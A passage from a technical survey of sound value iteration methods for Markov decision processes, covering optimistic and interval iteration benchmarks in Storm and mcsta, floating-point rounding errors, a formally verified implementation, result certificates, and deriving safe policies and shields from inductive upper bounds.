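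Conversely, if the solution is unique, a vector that the operator does not decrease at any state is a lower bound. Hartmanns and Kaminski use this to recover some of the work spent on a failed guess. When every entry of $u$ has risen, $u$ can replace $v$ as the starting point for further iterations.

### A rejected and an accepted guess

In the five-state example, the minimal risk is 0.25 at each of the three undecided states. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, value iteration first stops after about 58,000 rounds. The algorithm adds one millionth to each value and applies the operator:

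| State | Value iteration, $v$ | Guess, $u$ | Change after one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 0.2247506 | 0.2247516 | +0.0000010 |
| $s_1$ | 0.2248506 | 0.2248516 | +0.0000010 |
| $s_2$ | 0.2348498 | 0.2348508 | +0.0000002 |

All three values rise, so the algorithm rejects the guess after a single round.

The algorithm now halves the tolerance and resumes value iteration. The gap to 0.25 is about 25,000 times the last change, and a guess can succeed only when this gap is below ε. So the tolerance has to shrink by a factor of about 25,000. Fifteen guesses fail, each within three rounds, and the sixteenth succeeds after about 320,000 rounds in total.

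By then, $v$ is about 0.2499992 at $s_0$ and the guess is about 0.2500002. The guess is above 0.25 at all three states, but the first backup does not prove that it is an upper bound, because the values at $s_0$ and $s_1$ rise by about $3 \cdot 10^{-11}$ while the value at $s_2$ falls. A vector can therefore be a correct upper bound without being inductive. In the fourth round all three values fall, which proves that the guess in that round is an upper bound.

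Interval iteration needed about 331,000 rounds for the same accuracy and updated two vectors in each. Optimistic value iteration updates a second vector in fewer than 50 of its 320,000 rounds, so it does about half the work. It still can't finish until ordinary value iteration gets close to the true value from below. Sound value iteration avoids this delay on the example and finishes in three rounds.

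A better guess could help a designer who only wants to meet a limit. In this model, any vector with the same value at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ passes the test if that value is at least 0.25. The designer could therefore certify a limit of 0.26 with one backup per state and no value iteration. Hartmanns and Kaminski say that better guesses are the main room for improvement.

### End components and guesses that never settle

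The robot that can walk between rooms A and B shows why the algorithm often works without collapsing end components. For the maximum probability of a safe exit, value iteration finds the true value of 0.5 in both rooms, so the guess is $0.5+\varepsilon$ in both. The update gives A the value of B, and gives B the larger of A's value and the 0.5 from the stairs. Both values therefore stay at $0.5+\varepsilon$, and the guess passes. Interval iteration does not converge here without the collapse.

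Computing the minimal risk doesn't strictly need the earlier graph search either. Value iteration computes a risk of 0 in both rooms, since the robot can keep walking. With a relative error, the guess is $0 \cdot (1+\varepsilon) = 0$. The operator leaves this guess unchanged, which proves that the risk is exactly 0.

Minimal expected rewards are an exception. If the agent can loop without collecting any reward, the least solution of the equation may be too low, and Park induction would prove a bound only on this wrong value. Hartmanns and Kaminski therefore remove such loops first.

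The algorithm may also fail to terminate. If the guess for the robot is 0.51 in room A and 0.52 in room B, each round swaps the two values. One always rises while the other falls, so the algorithm never accepts the guess.

Something similar can happen without an end component. Suppose that each walk to the other room succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise ends in a safe exit or a fall with equal probability. The true value is still 0.5. The guess of 0.51 and 0.52 becomes 0.518 and 0.509, then 0.5081 and 0.5162. Both values converge to 0.5, but in every round one increases and the other decreases.

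Keeping the smaller of the old and new values would work in both examples. The first guess becomes 0.51 in both rooms, and the second becomes 0.51 and 0.509. Both vectors pass the test.

Hartmanns and Kaminski acknowledge that their method is a semi-algorithm, meaning that any answer it gives is correct but it may run forever. They had seen it fail to terminate only in artificial examples, with guesses that their implementation would not make. But their benchmark collection contained hardly any end components that could cause this. In a later comparison on models chosen for their end components, Hartmanns and colleagues found several where the method terminated only if the tool collapsed the components first. A tool that skips the collapse may therefore run forever, though any answer it gives is still correct.

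### Faster in mcsta, and again in Storm

Hartmanns and Kaminski built their algorithm into mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset. They compared it with the other methods on 47 probability problems and 47 expected-reward problems from a public benchmark collection, with the relative error set to $10^{-6}$. They left out problems that every method solved in under a second.

All the sound methods returned correct results wherever a reference value was available, while ordinary value iteration was sometimes wrong. On most problems, optimistic value iteration took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, and it rarely took more than twice as long. Many of the larger slowdowns occurred on problems where ordinary value iteration had stopped too early, such as Haddad and Monmege's chain, so the extra time went into correcting its result.

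For probabilities, there was no clearly fastest method among optimistic value iteration, interval iteration and sound value iteration when each did only the preparation it required and the running time included that preparation. When all methods received the same fully prepared model and only the later calculation was timed, optimistic value iteration was faster on all but six problems. Two of the six came from zeroconf, a network protocol model on which sound value iteration needs particularly few rounds.

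Optimistic value iteration had a larger advantage for expected rewards. Interval iteration did poorly there because its starting bounds were far too high, whereas optimistic value iteration needs no starting bound. Optimistic value iteration also beat sound value iteration on most of these problems, though by a smaller margin.

Quatmann, one of the two inventors of sound value iteration, then repeated the comparison in Storm. *What is the Best Algorithm for Probabilistic Model Checking?* (Quatmann, 2022) used 374 problems, including the 79 from the conference version of Hartmanns and Kaminski's paper. Both methods solved 285 of the 374 within two seconds, and 18 remained unsolved after half an hour. Optimistic value iteration was faster on the vast majority of the rest.

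This result is useful because optimistic value iteration kept its advantage over its closest competitor in two tools that differ in almost everything else. Storm collapses end components and searches for states with probability 1 before it starts, while mcsta does so only when correctness requires it. Storm also solves the strongly connected parts of a model one at a time, whereas mcsta treated the whole model at once.

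### What the tools offer

Storm and mcsta now share most of their methods. Hartmanns and colleagues used the following in their 2026 comparison:

| Method | Storm | mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | yes | yes |
| Interval, sound and optimistic value iteration | yes | yes |
| Rational search (exact) | yes | no |
| Policy iteration | yes | no |
| Linear programming | Gurobi, GLPK, SoPlex, Z3 | COPT, CPLEX, Glop, Gurobi, HiGHS, lp_solve, Mosek |

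PRISM offers interval iteration as well as ordinary value iteration, and its recent linear programming option gives users another choice.

According to Azeem and colleagues, value iteration was still the default in both PRISM and Storm in 2025. A user who needs a guaranteed bound should therefore select a sound method explicitly.

An absolute error of ε means the result differs from the true probability by at most ε, while a relative error of ε means it differs by at most ε times the true probability. The difference matters for rare disasters. If the true risk is $10^{-8}$ and the limit is $10^{-7}$, an absolute error of $10^{-6}$ is too coarse to show that the limit is met. A relative error of 1% would give an upper bound close to $10^{-8}$, which is below the limit. For risks near one half, the same ε allows only about twice as much error in the absolute setting as in the relative one.

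Storm has included sound value iteration since version 1.2.2 in 2018. The same release added a topological solver, which applies the chosen method to each strongly connected component in turn, and enabled it by default.

Hartmanns and colleagues found that this decomposition made optimistic value iteration much faster on many problems, but made ordinary value iteration more than 30 times slower on several models with end components or grids. They suspect that Storm's implementation handles large numbers of small parts inefficiently.

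According to Storm's *Releases* page, version 1.8.0 revised all the variants of value iteration and fixed a bug in the heuristic for optimistic value iteration. A bad guess from this heuristic can waste time or prevent termination, but the test in step 4 still prevents an unsound result. Version 1.11.0 (2025) added another variant, called guessing value iteration, and support for discounted properties.

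Users can now work with Storm from Python instead of the command line. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an MDP, check it and extract the resulting policy, and also covers interval MDPs.

### When exact arithmetic is practical

All the methods above normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors can invalidate even a proven bound. Storm can instead compute exact fractions in several ways. Rational search runs ordinary value iteration, looks for a fraction near each state's value and checks whether these fractions solve the equations exactly. If they don't, it continues iterating. Policy iteration can solve each policy's Markov chain exactly, and two of Storm's linear programming solvers also support exact arithmetic.

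The difficulty is that exact fractions can become very long. In Hartmanns and colleagues' main test of 80 problems, the numbers solved were:

| Exact method in Storm | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Policy iteration, part by part | 48 to 50 |
| Policy iteration on the whole model | 27 |
| Rational search | 25 |
| Linear programming with SoPlex | 10 |
| Linear programming with Z3 | 1 |

The range in the first row covers three ways of dividing up the model or its Markov chains. Starting from a policy found by ordinary value iteration increased the number further. This is safe because policy iteration can start from any policy, and exact calculations then detect every possible improvement. Exact policy iteration from such a starting policy is therefore a realistic way to avoid all rounding errors in a model of moderate size.

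### A wider comparison

Hartmanns and colleagues first published their comparison in 2023 and largely rewrote it for the 2026 journal version. The 2023 version recommended optimistic value iteration for the standard benchmarks. But these benchmarks contained no problematic end components, so they provided little evidence of how well the methods handle such components.

For the new version, the researchers assembled three larger collections: 366 standard problems, 47 grid worlds, and 36 problems chosen for their end components, some of which are also grid worlds. They selected the 80 problems of the main test from these collections, considering only those that took at least one method more than five seconds. They kept a fourth collection separate, with 200 problems from the monitoring of running systems.

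On the 80 problems, the sound methods provided their guarantee with little loss of performance. In Storm, optimistic value iteration and interval iteration each solved 77, while ordinary value iteration gave 74 correct answers. Ordinary value iteration was the fastest overall, but five of its answers were wrong by more than 0.1%, whereas Storm's three sound methods returned no wrong answers.

The same algorithms did worse in mcsta. Optimistic value iteration returned 2 wrong results, sound value iteration 13 and interval iteration 12. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. An algorithm's soundness proof doesn't guarantee a correct result if the program first changes the model incorrectly. Optimistic value iteration requires the least preparation, so it has less code where such a bug could occur.

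The new results also weakened the case for a single best sound method. Each of the three methods was faster on some problems, and switching from Storm to mcsta could change the running time as much as switching algorithms. Hartmanns and colleagues suggest that inefficient implementations or different test problems may explain why interval iteration had looked so much worse in earlier papers.

Linear programming remained slower than value iteration. Gurobi was the best of the solvers. Its dual simplex method, which can take exponential time, solved 47 problems, while its barrier method, which is guaranteed to run in polynomial time, solved 42. In a separate test, using 16 processor threads instead of 4 raised Gurobi's total from 49 to 55, still well below the total for value iteration.

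Gurobi's results also depend heavily on the benchmarks. Its primal simplex method solved the fewest problems of any Gurobi setting in 2023 but the most on the new collection.

The order in which a tool stores the states affects the running time. Storm and mcsta normally update the states closest to the end of a run first, so new values spread quickly towards the start. With a random order, value iteration was two to eight times slower and policy iteration solved nine fewer problems, although reversing the usual order seemed to help policy iteration.

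### Matching the method to the model

Optimistic value iteration is a good first choice when ordinary value iteration converges quickly, as it does on most standard benchmarks. The initial guess is then likely to pass the check, and the guarantee takes only a few extra rounds. The method is an especially good choice for expected rewards because it needs no starting bound.

Sound value iteration is worth choosing for models like the five-state example, where runs are long but all undecided states have similar values. For other models, optimistic value iteration is the better choice, based on the tests in both tools.

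Models with many end components are better suited to a tool that collapses the end components first. Interval iteration and optimistic value iteration are both reasonable after that, and interval iteration has the advantage of being certain to terminate. However, collapsing takes time on every model, and Hartmanns and colleagues found that it often slowed down problems that didn't need it.

Policy iteration and linear programming do best on models whose runs keep returning to the start. The 200 monitoring problems have this structure, and value iteration was clearly slower on them and often gave wrong results. Each return takes the process back through the same states, so information about the outcome spreads slowly in value iteration. Policy iteration avoids this delay because it solves the equations for a whole policy at once.

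Hartmanns and colleagues' artificial chains combine long runs with misleading choices, since each state offers both a slow action and a shortcut. With 41 states, the true minimum and maximum probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.5 in both tools. Storm's floating-point policy iteration was accurate to within 0.01 up to this size and failed on longer chains. The linear programming solvers failed at lengths between 37 and 69 states or soon after, depending on the solver, and tightening their tolerances only postponed the failure. The sound versions of value iteration remained correct but became extremely slow. Storm's exact arithmetic also gave the right answer but took more time.

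For users who must solve one difficult model, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend trying four configurations that together come close to the best time on most problems. Two use ordinary value iteration, one uses policy iteration with an approximate solver, and one uses mcsta's interval iteration. Only mcsta's interval iteration is designed to give a guaranteed bound, and it is one of the implementations that returned wrong results. The four are therefore useful for finding a fast estimate or a promising policy, but certifying that policy still requires a sound method. That method can start from the Markov chain that the policy produces, so it no longer has to search over actions.

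## Rounding errors, verified code and certificates, 2021 to 2026

The proofs behind interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration assume exact arithmetic. Model checkers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. This rounding can make a computed bound wrong. Programming mistakes can too, and they probably caused some of mcsta's wrong answers on models with end components. Since 2021, researchers have worked on controlling the rounding, proving the program correct, and checking each result with a second, much simpler program.

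### How rounding lowers an upper bound

The standard format, IEEE 754 double precision, stores each number in 64 bits. It can represent 1/2 exactly, but not 1/10. By default, the processor rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number the format can represent. Just above 0.5, these numbers are about $1.1 \cdot 10^{-16}$ apart, so adding a positive number smaller than half that distance to 0.5 gives 0.5 again.

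Hartmanns demonstrates the problem on a model with five states and no choices. Suppose its target is an unsafe state. The process goes there directly with probability 0.5. With probability $10^{-6}$ it enters a side path, where it needs two more steps, each with probability $10^{-6}$, to reach the unsafe state. In all other cases it ends safely. The risk is

$$0.5 + 10^{-6} \cdot 10^{-6} \cdot 10^{-6} = 0.5 + 10^{-18}.$$

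Interval iteration finds an upper value of about $10^{-12}$ at the start of the side path. The next backup computes $0.5 + 10^{-6} \cdot 10^{-12}$ and rounds it to 0.5, the nearest number in the format, so the upper bound is below the true risk.

In 2021, Hartmanns used three tools to check whether the risk was at most 0.5. The risk is above 0.5, but Storm reported that the bound held, even with its option for sound methods. So did mcsta with interval iteration, sound value iteration, optimistic value iteration and linear programming, and it gave the interval as [0.5, 0.5]. PRISM's interval iteration gave the correct result when the allowed error was $10^{-11}$ or more and the wrong result when it was $10^{-12}$ or less. PRISM and Storm were both correct when they used exact fractions.

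An error of $10^{-18}$ rarely matters by itself, but ordinary probabilities can produce one. A chain of eighteen steps with probability 0.1 each is enough, and protocols that retry a failed message often contain such chains.

Rounding errors can also add up. In a Markov chain, if every backup is off by at most δ, the values the iteration settles on can be off by up to δ times the average length of a run. In the running example, where runs take about 25,000 steps, a δ of $10^{-16}$ allows an error of $2.5 \cdot 10^{-12}$. This is harmless if the user wants an accuracy of $10^{-6}$. In Haddad and Monmege's chain with 101 states, runs take more than $10^{15}$ steps on average, so the same δ allows an error of more than 0.1.

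### Rounding each bound outwards

A program can also tell the processor to round every result up, or every result down. Hartmanns rounds down whenever interval iteration updates the lower vector and up whenever it updates the upper one. Let $B$ be the exact Bellman operator and $B_\uparrow$ the version that rounds up. If $y$ is an upper bound on the minimal risk $\beta^*$, then

$$B_\uparrow(y) \;\ge\; B(y) \;\ge\; B(\beta^*) = \beta^* .$$

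The first inequality holds because rounding up never decreases the result, and the second because $B$ is monotone. The same argument with the inequalities reversed applies to the lower vector.

Most transition probabilities also cannot be represented exactly in floating-point form, so Hartmanns changed mcsta to keep them as fractions and convert each one twice, rounding down for the lower vector and up for the upper one. mcsta also rounds the width of the interval up before comparing it with ε, and returns the whole interval instead of its midpoint.

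On the five-state test model, the upper bound becomes the next floating-point number above 0.5, about $0.5 + 1.1 \cdot 10^{-16}$, while the lower bound stays at 0.5. The interval contains the true risk, but 0.5 meets the limit and larger values exceed it, so the tool correctly returns "unknown".

Outward rounding can stop the interval from shrinking. Close to the true value, one iteration may improve a bound by less than the distance between neighbouring floating-point numbers, and rounding then cancels the improvement. Hartmanns's version therefore also stops when a full iteration changes nothing, and returns a correct interval that is wider than the user asked for. Even ordinary rounding can stop the iteration early. For a competition in 2020, mcsta ran value iteration until the values no longer changed, and on 9 of the 44 problems it attempted this way, the result was still off by more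 than the allowed error.

### The cost of directed rounding

On most processors in 2021, the rounding direction was a global setting that a program had to switch. Interval iteration normally updates the lower and upper values of one state before moving to the next, which takes two switches per state in every round. Haddad and Monmege's chain with 41 states needs about 7 million rounds, or about 574 million switches.

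Hartmanns measured the cost on 31 benchmark problems and four computers:

| Way of controlling the rounding | Effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Standard C function, on Windows | drastically longer |
| Direct processor instructions, on a recent Intel laptop | about twice as long |
| All lower values first, then all upper values | almost no extra cost for rounding, but this order alone can take up to twice as long |
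| AVX-512 instructions | almost no extra cost |

AVX-512 is a newer set of processor instructions, each of which can specify its own rounding direction. Only the Intel laptop supported AVX-512, which was the fastest option there. Switching to 32-bit numbers didn't help, because the larger rounding steps slowed or stopped convergence on several problems.

Java, C# and Python give no control over the rounding direction, so Hartmanns wrote this part of mcsta in C. A C compiler may merge two calculations that differ only in their rounding direction, which would remove the protection against rounding errors, so he checked the generated machine code by hand to make sure it had not.

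### A machine-checked proof of interval iteration

In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove a working program correct. The user supplies the main steps of a proof, and Isabelle/HOL accepts the theorem only if a small kernel can derive it from the axioms.

They first proved, for the algorithm on real numbers, that the two vectors are valid bounds after every round, that merging zero-risk states or collapsing end components leaves the true values unchanged, and that the vectors converge within Haddad and Monmege's limit on the number of rounds.

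They then replaced the parts of this abstract algorithm with more concrete ones, proving at each step that the bounds stay valid. The most important step replaces each real number with a floating-point number that is certain to lie below it or certain to lie above it. This avoids estimating the size of the rounding errors, but every operation needs its own proof.

Taking a minimum preserves lower bounds. Suppose two actions have true risks of 0.5 and 0.6, and the program has lower bounds of 0.4 and 0.3 for them. It picks 0.3, which belongs to the wrong action but is still a lower bound on the true minimum of 0.5. Multiplication preserves lower bounds only for nonnegative numbers. For example, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but $(-2)\cdot(-2) = 4$ is not a lower bound on $1 \cdot 1$. Kohlen and colleagues therefore exclude negative numbers, which aren't needed for probabilities.

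The last step produces code in LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers translate into machine instructions, and the final theorem covers this code. If the program receives a well-formed, prepared MDP whose size fits in a 64-bit number, it returns two arrays of floating-point numbers that bound the true minimal probability of every state from below and above. The same approach covers maximal probabilities.

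The theorem doesn't guarantee how close the two arrays are. Kohlen and colleagues proved convergence only for real numbers, since rounding can make the floating-point version stop converging early. A limit on the number of iterations ensures that the program ends. The part they proved is the essential one for a safety limit, because an upper bound that is too high may prevent the user from certifying a safe policy but cannot lead them to certify an unsafe one.

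Kohlen and colleagues found a gap in the earlier theory of interval iteration, but no false result. Haddad and Monmege had claimed, without giving details, that every policy in the merged model has a counterpart in the original with the same minimal probability, and vice versa. Kohlen and colleagues instead proved that, for every $n$, the two models have the same minimal probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps, from which the result follows.

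They also mention that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that shows up on only 1 of 78 models in a standard benchmark set, and that mcsta's unverified interval iteration for expected rewards diverges on some inputs.

Kohlen and colleagues built the verified program into mcsta and ran it on 49 problems with between 1 million and 100 million states. It reached an accuracy of $10^{-6}$ on every problem. Its running times were comparable to those of two unverified versions, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding, although verified programs are often orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones. The verified program and the unverified version with directed rounding each used about 20% more memory than the version with ordinary rounding.

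### Certificates for upper and lower bounds

Proving a program correct takes a lot of work, and any change needs a new proof. With a certificate, the solver can remain unverified because it returns extra data with its answer, and a small checker uses that data to confirm the answer.

The certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues contain a value $x(s)$ for every state and, for lower bounds, a rank $r(s)$, which is a natural number or infinity. Let $B_{\min}$ and $B_{\max}$ be the Bellman operators for minimal and maximal risk. The checker confirms these conditions at every state:

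| Claim about the risk from $s$ | Condition on values | Condition on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy has risk at most $x(s)$ | $B_{\min}(x) \le x$ | none |
| Every policy has risk at most $x(s)$ | $B_{\max}(x) \le x$ | none |
| Every policy has risk at least $x(s)$ | $x \le B_{\min}(x)$ | every action may lead to a lower rank |
| Some policy has risk at least $x(s)$ | $x \le B_{\max}(x)$ | an action that supports $x(s)$ may lead to a lower rank |

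An action supports $x(s)$ if the average of $x$ over its next states is at least $x(s)$. The rank conditions apply to every state that has a finite rank and is not itself unsafe. A state with infinite rank must have value 0.

The first two rows describe inductive upper bounds, which are correct by Park induction. Lower bounds need ranks because a value may be supported only by itself, like the value 1 at $s_4$ in the running example's all-ones vector.

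For the third row, the rank condition at a state that is not unsafe is

$$r(s) \;\ge\; 1 + \max_{a}\; \min_{s' \text{ possible after } a} r(s') .$$

Whichever action the agent picks in a state with rank 3, it therefore has some chance of moving to a state with rank 2 or less. The same argument applies at each lower rank until the agent can reach an unsafe state, so a finite rank proves that every policy has some risk of reaching one. At $s_4$ the condition becomes $r(s_4) \ge 1 + r(s_4)$, which only infinity satisfies. The value at $s_4$ must then be 0, so the checker rejects the all-ones vector.

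A valid certificate assigns the value 0.24 to $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, 1 to $s_3$ and 0 to $s_4$. Its ranks from $s_0$ to $s_4$ are 3, 2, 1, 0 and infinity. One backup leaves $s_0$ and $s_1$ at 0.24 and raises $s_2$ to 0.244, so every policy has a risk of at least 0.24.

The ranks also rule out false lower bounds in end components. The robot that can walk between rooms A and B has a minimal risk of 0, but the value 0.5 in both rooms satisfies $x \le B_{\min}(x)$. To certify 0.5 as a lower bound, A would need a higher rank than B, because the robot's only move from A is to B. B would also need a higher rank than A, because one of its actions leads only to A. No finite ranks satisfy both requirements.

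The fourth row applies to the robot's largest probability of a safe exit, with the exit as the target. A value of 1 in both rooms passes the test on values, but only through the walking action, so finite ranks are again impossible. The correct value of 0.5 passes through the stairs action, which gives B rank 1 and A rank 2, so the certificate is valid.

Because of the ranks, the checker doesn't have to verify that the solver collapsed end components correctly. Kohlen and colleagues had considered a simpler scheme based only on values, but it would have needed a separate certificate for the collapsing. Expected rewards are harder to certify. If a run that never reaches the goal counts as having infinite reward, both upper and lower bounds need ranks.

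### The cost of producing and checking certificates

Exact policy iteration produces a certificate with almost no extra computation, because the exact values satisfy the conditions for both upper and lower bounds. In exact arithmetic, the two vectors of interval iteration would satisfy them too, but ordinary rounding can leave an upper value slightly too low relative to its neighbours. The checker uses exact fractions, so it detects that a backup raises this value and rejects the certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason.

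Directed rounding made more of them valid. Chatterjee and colleagues also tried smoothing, which mixes the old values with the new ones in each round:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \gamma\, x + (1-\gamma)\, B(x).$$

This does not change the fixed points. It eventually makes the values move strictly in one direction, which leaves some room for rounding errors, but it also slows convergence. The best version of interval iteration combined directed rounding with $\gamma = 0.05$, so each iteration made 95% of its usual progress.

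The team added these methods to Storm and allowed each run 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. Exact policy iteration or the best version of interval iteration, or both, solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. The typical costs were:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Producing a certificate with exact policy iteration | up to twice the usual running time |
| Producing one with interval iteration | 1.5 to 4 times the usual running time |
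| Checking it, up to about 100,000 states | a few seconds |
| Checking it, up to about 1 million states | usually under 30 seconds |

On models with more than 10 million states, Storm usually timed out before producing a certificate. The checker, which the team proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, spent much of its time reading its input files. During development, the certificates exposed bugs in the new Storm code.

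### Certificates for several objectives

A designer may want one policy that meets several requirements at once. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a server that should answer every request with probability above 0.9 and keep its probability of failure below 0.01. They use Farkas certificates, which are solutions to a set of linear inequalities.

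To prove that a suitable policy exists, the certificate gives a number $y(s,a)$ for every state and action. It can be read as the expected number of times the policy uses action $a$ in state $s$. If the target of objective $i$ is $G_i$ and its required probability is $\lambda_i$, the conditions are

$$\sum_a y(s,a) \;\le\; [s \text{ is the start}] + \sum_{s',a'} y(s',a')\,P(s',a',s) \quad\text{for every state } s,$$

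$$\sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,P(s,a,G_i) \;\ge\; \lambda_i \quad\text{for every objective } i .$$

The bracket is 1 for the start state and 0 otherwise. The first condition keeps the number of visits to a state in the certificate from exceeding the number of arrivals. The second adds up the chances of moving into the target.

In the running example, the slow action gives 25,000 visits to $s_0$, 250 to $s_1$ and 2.5 to $s_2$. Arrivals at $s_0$ equal its visits, since $1 + 0.99 \cdot 25{,}000 + 0.99 \cdot 250 + 0.6 \cdot 2.5 = 25{,}000$, and the other two states also balance. The probability of the safe finish is $2.5 \cdot 0.3 = 0.75$. Each further objective adds one inequality on the same visit counts $y$, so a solution proves that a single policy meets all the requirements.

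A different certificate proves that no such policy exists. It assigns each objective a weight and gives a lower bound on the weighted sum of the failure probabilities that holds under every policy. If this bound is too high for all the objectives to be met together, every policy fails at least one.

Objectives can also concern what happens infinitely often, such as a robot returning to its charger. The agent must then be able to stay in a suitable end component, so the certificate must also prove that the solver found the end components correctly. For each component, one set of ranks shows that every state can reach a chosen state, and another shows that the chosen state can reach all the others. A third set, adapted from Chatterjee and colleagues' ranks, shows that none of the components could be larger. The certificates grow linearly with the size of the model but exponentially with the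 number of objectives.

Certifying the end components added less than 25% to the running time on about 88% of 167 models. On 165 problems with such objectives, producing the full certificate often took at most twice as long as solving the problem without one, though a few took far longer. For a single reachability objective, Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates were faster to produce, because Farkas certificates need an extra calculation for the visit counts. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) studies certificates for games against an opponent.

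### What still has to be trusted

Users of Hartmanns's directed rounding still have to trust all of the code, including the parts he checked by hand. Kohlen and colleagues' proof removes this need for the main loop of interval iteration, but users still have to trust Isabelle's kernel, the processor and the compiler that translates LLVM code.

The verified loop also depends on the rest of mcsta, which reads the model file, builds the states and prepares the MDP. A small unverified program then converts the exact probabilities into floating-point numbers. Verified code finds the end components, but the code that merges them is unverified, and Kohlen and colleagues plan to replace that code next.

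Certificates allow the checker to reject an incorrect bound, whether the error came from the solver's rounding, preparation or main loop. But the checker receives the MDP from Storm, and nobody has verified the code that builds this MDP from the model file or the code that writes and reads the files. If a bug in Storm dropped the risky action β from the running example, the checker would accept a certificate that every policy has a risk of at most 0.26, although always using β has a risk of 0.79 in the user's model.

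Both approaches also take the model file itself as correct, so they cannot detect a transition probability that is wrong for the real system.

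## From a bound to a safe policy and a shield, 2018 to 2025

An upper bound on the minimal risk shows that some policy keeps the risk within a limit, but an agent needs to know which actions that policy takes. If the bound is inductive, a designer can read a suitable policy directly from it. The same kind of bound can protect an agent that is still learning and trying many policies. A shield is a component that restricts such an agent to choices from which it can still meet the limit.

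### Reading a policy from an upper bound

Let β be an inductive upper bound on the minimal risk, meaning that the Bellman operator $B$ does not increase β at any state. In every state, let the policy σ pick the action with the lowest expected value of β at the next state. The risk of σ from any state $s$ is then at most $\beta(s)$.

To prove this, let $T_\sigma$ be the operator that gives each state the average for the action σ picks there and keeps unsafe states at 1. Since σ always picks the minimising action,

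$$T_\sigma(\beta) = B(\beta) \le \beta .$$

This makes β an inductive upper bound for the Markov chain that σ produces, so by Park induction the risk of σ is at most β at every state.

In the five-state example, the vector with 0.3 at $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ is inductive. At $s_0$, the slow action has an average of 0.3 and the fast action has an average of $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.3 = 0.65$. The policy therefore uses the slow action and has a true risk of 0.25, which is within the bound of 0.3.

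The proof only requires σ to pick an action whose average is at most $\beta(s)$, even if it isn't the best action. An agent can therefore switch among such actions, at random or depending on the history, and its risk from $s$ stays within $\beta(s)$. This gives a simple shield, but a very strict one if β is close to the minimal risk, because then hardly any action except the safest has a low enough average.

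### Policies without a certificate

Ordinary value iteration also produces a policy, which picks the action with the lowest average of the final vector. That vector is a lower bound, so the proof above doesn't apply, and the policy can be much riskier than necessary.

Suppose $s_0$ has only the slow action and an emergency exit, which leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.01 and to the safe finish otherwise. The minimal risk at $s_0$ is now 0.01. With an absolute threshold of $10^{-4}$, value iteration still stops after three rounds, with the value 0.00001 at $s_0$. The slow action has an average of about 0.00002, far below the exit's 0.01, so the policy uses the slow action. That policy's true risk is 0.25, 25 times the minimum.

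After one round of interval iteration, the policy that is greedy for the upper vector takes the exit. The vector is 0.01 at $s_0$ and 1 at $s_1$, so the slow action averages $0.01 \cdot 1 + 0.99 \cdot 0.01 = 0.0199$, compared with 0.01 for the exit. Unfinished runs count as disasters in the upper vector, so a long delay can't make an action look safe.

Haddad and Monmege prove that the lower vector also gives an optimal policy once interval iteration is accurate enough to determine the exact values, though this may take an enormous number of rounds.

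A policy chosen using exact values may still fail to reach the goal. When the robot from the two-room example is in room B, its largest probability of a safe exit is 0.5 whether it walks back to A or takes the stairs. A policy that picks any action with the highest value may choose to walk back, and the robot then circles forever. Collapsing the end component prevents this by removing the walking action. The ranks in Chatterjee and colleagues' certificates also solve the problem, because the robot can pick an action that supports the value and may lead to a lower rank.

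Circling is harmless when the aim is only to avoid unsafe states, although the robot doesn't get anything done.

### Which algorithms deliver an inductive bound

With exact arithmetic, interval iteration produces an inductive upper bound in every round. Its upper values never rise, so $B(y_k) = y_{k+1} \le y_k$, which is the condition for $y_k$ to be inductive. The Gauss-Seidel variant, which updates the states one at a time, preserves this property. The midpoint of the lower and upper vectors is not inductive in general, so a tool that returns only the midpoint doesn't provide a certificate.

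Optimistic value iteration delivers an inductive bound by construction, because it accepts a guess only after checking that a backup raises no entry.

Sound value iteration is different. Its upper bound $x_k + y_k u$ is correct at every state but may not be inductive. Consider a model with no choices and four undecided states. State $a$ leads to $b$ or to a safe finish, with probability 0.5 each, and $b$ leads to $c$ or to a safe finish in the same way. State $c$ leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to $d$. State $d$ leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe finish. After two rounds, the largest ratio is 0.19, and the bounds are:

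| State | True risk | Sound value iteration's bound | After one backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.06775 |
| $b$ | 0.095 | 0.1355 | 0.095 |
| $c$ | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| $d$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bound at $a$ is exact, but the bound at its successor $b$ is too high, so the backup raises the value at $a$. A tool can detect this problem with one further check, by treating the result of sound value iteration as a guess and testing it as optimistic value iteration does. The vector in the last column passes this test because the next backup lowers the value at $a$ to 0.0475 and leaves the other values unchanged.

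One can safely add a margin to a bound, for example to allow for rounding, by adding the same amount at all undecided states, because no average can then rise by more than the margin. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that raising individual values can make a vector lose the inductive property. In the five-state example, raising only $s_2$ from 0.3 to 0.5 gives $s_1$ an average of 0.302, which is above its value of 0.3.

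### Shields that allow no risk

Reinforcement learning agents try bad actions as they learn, so certifying the final policy doesn't protect them during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) proposed a shield that prevents every unsafe action during learning. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic and supplies an abstract model of the environment, and an algorithm constructs the shield from both.

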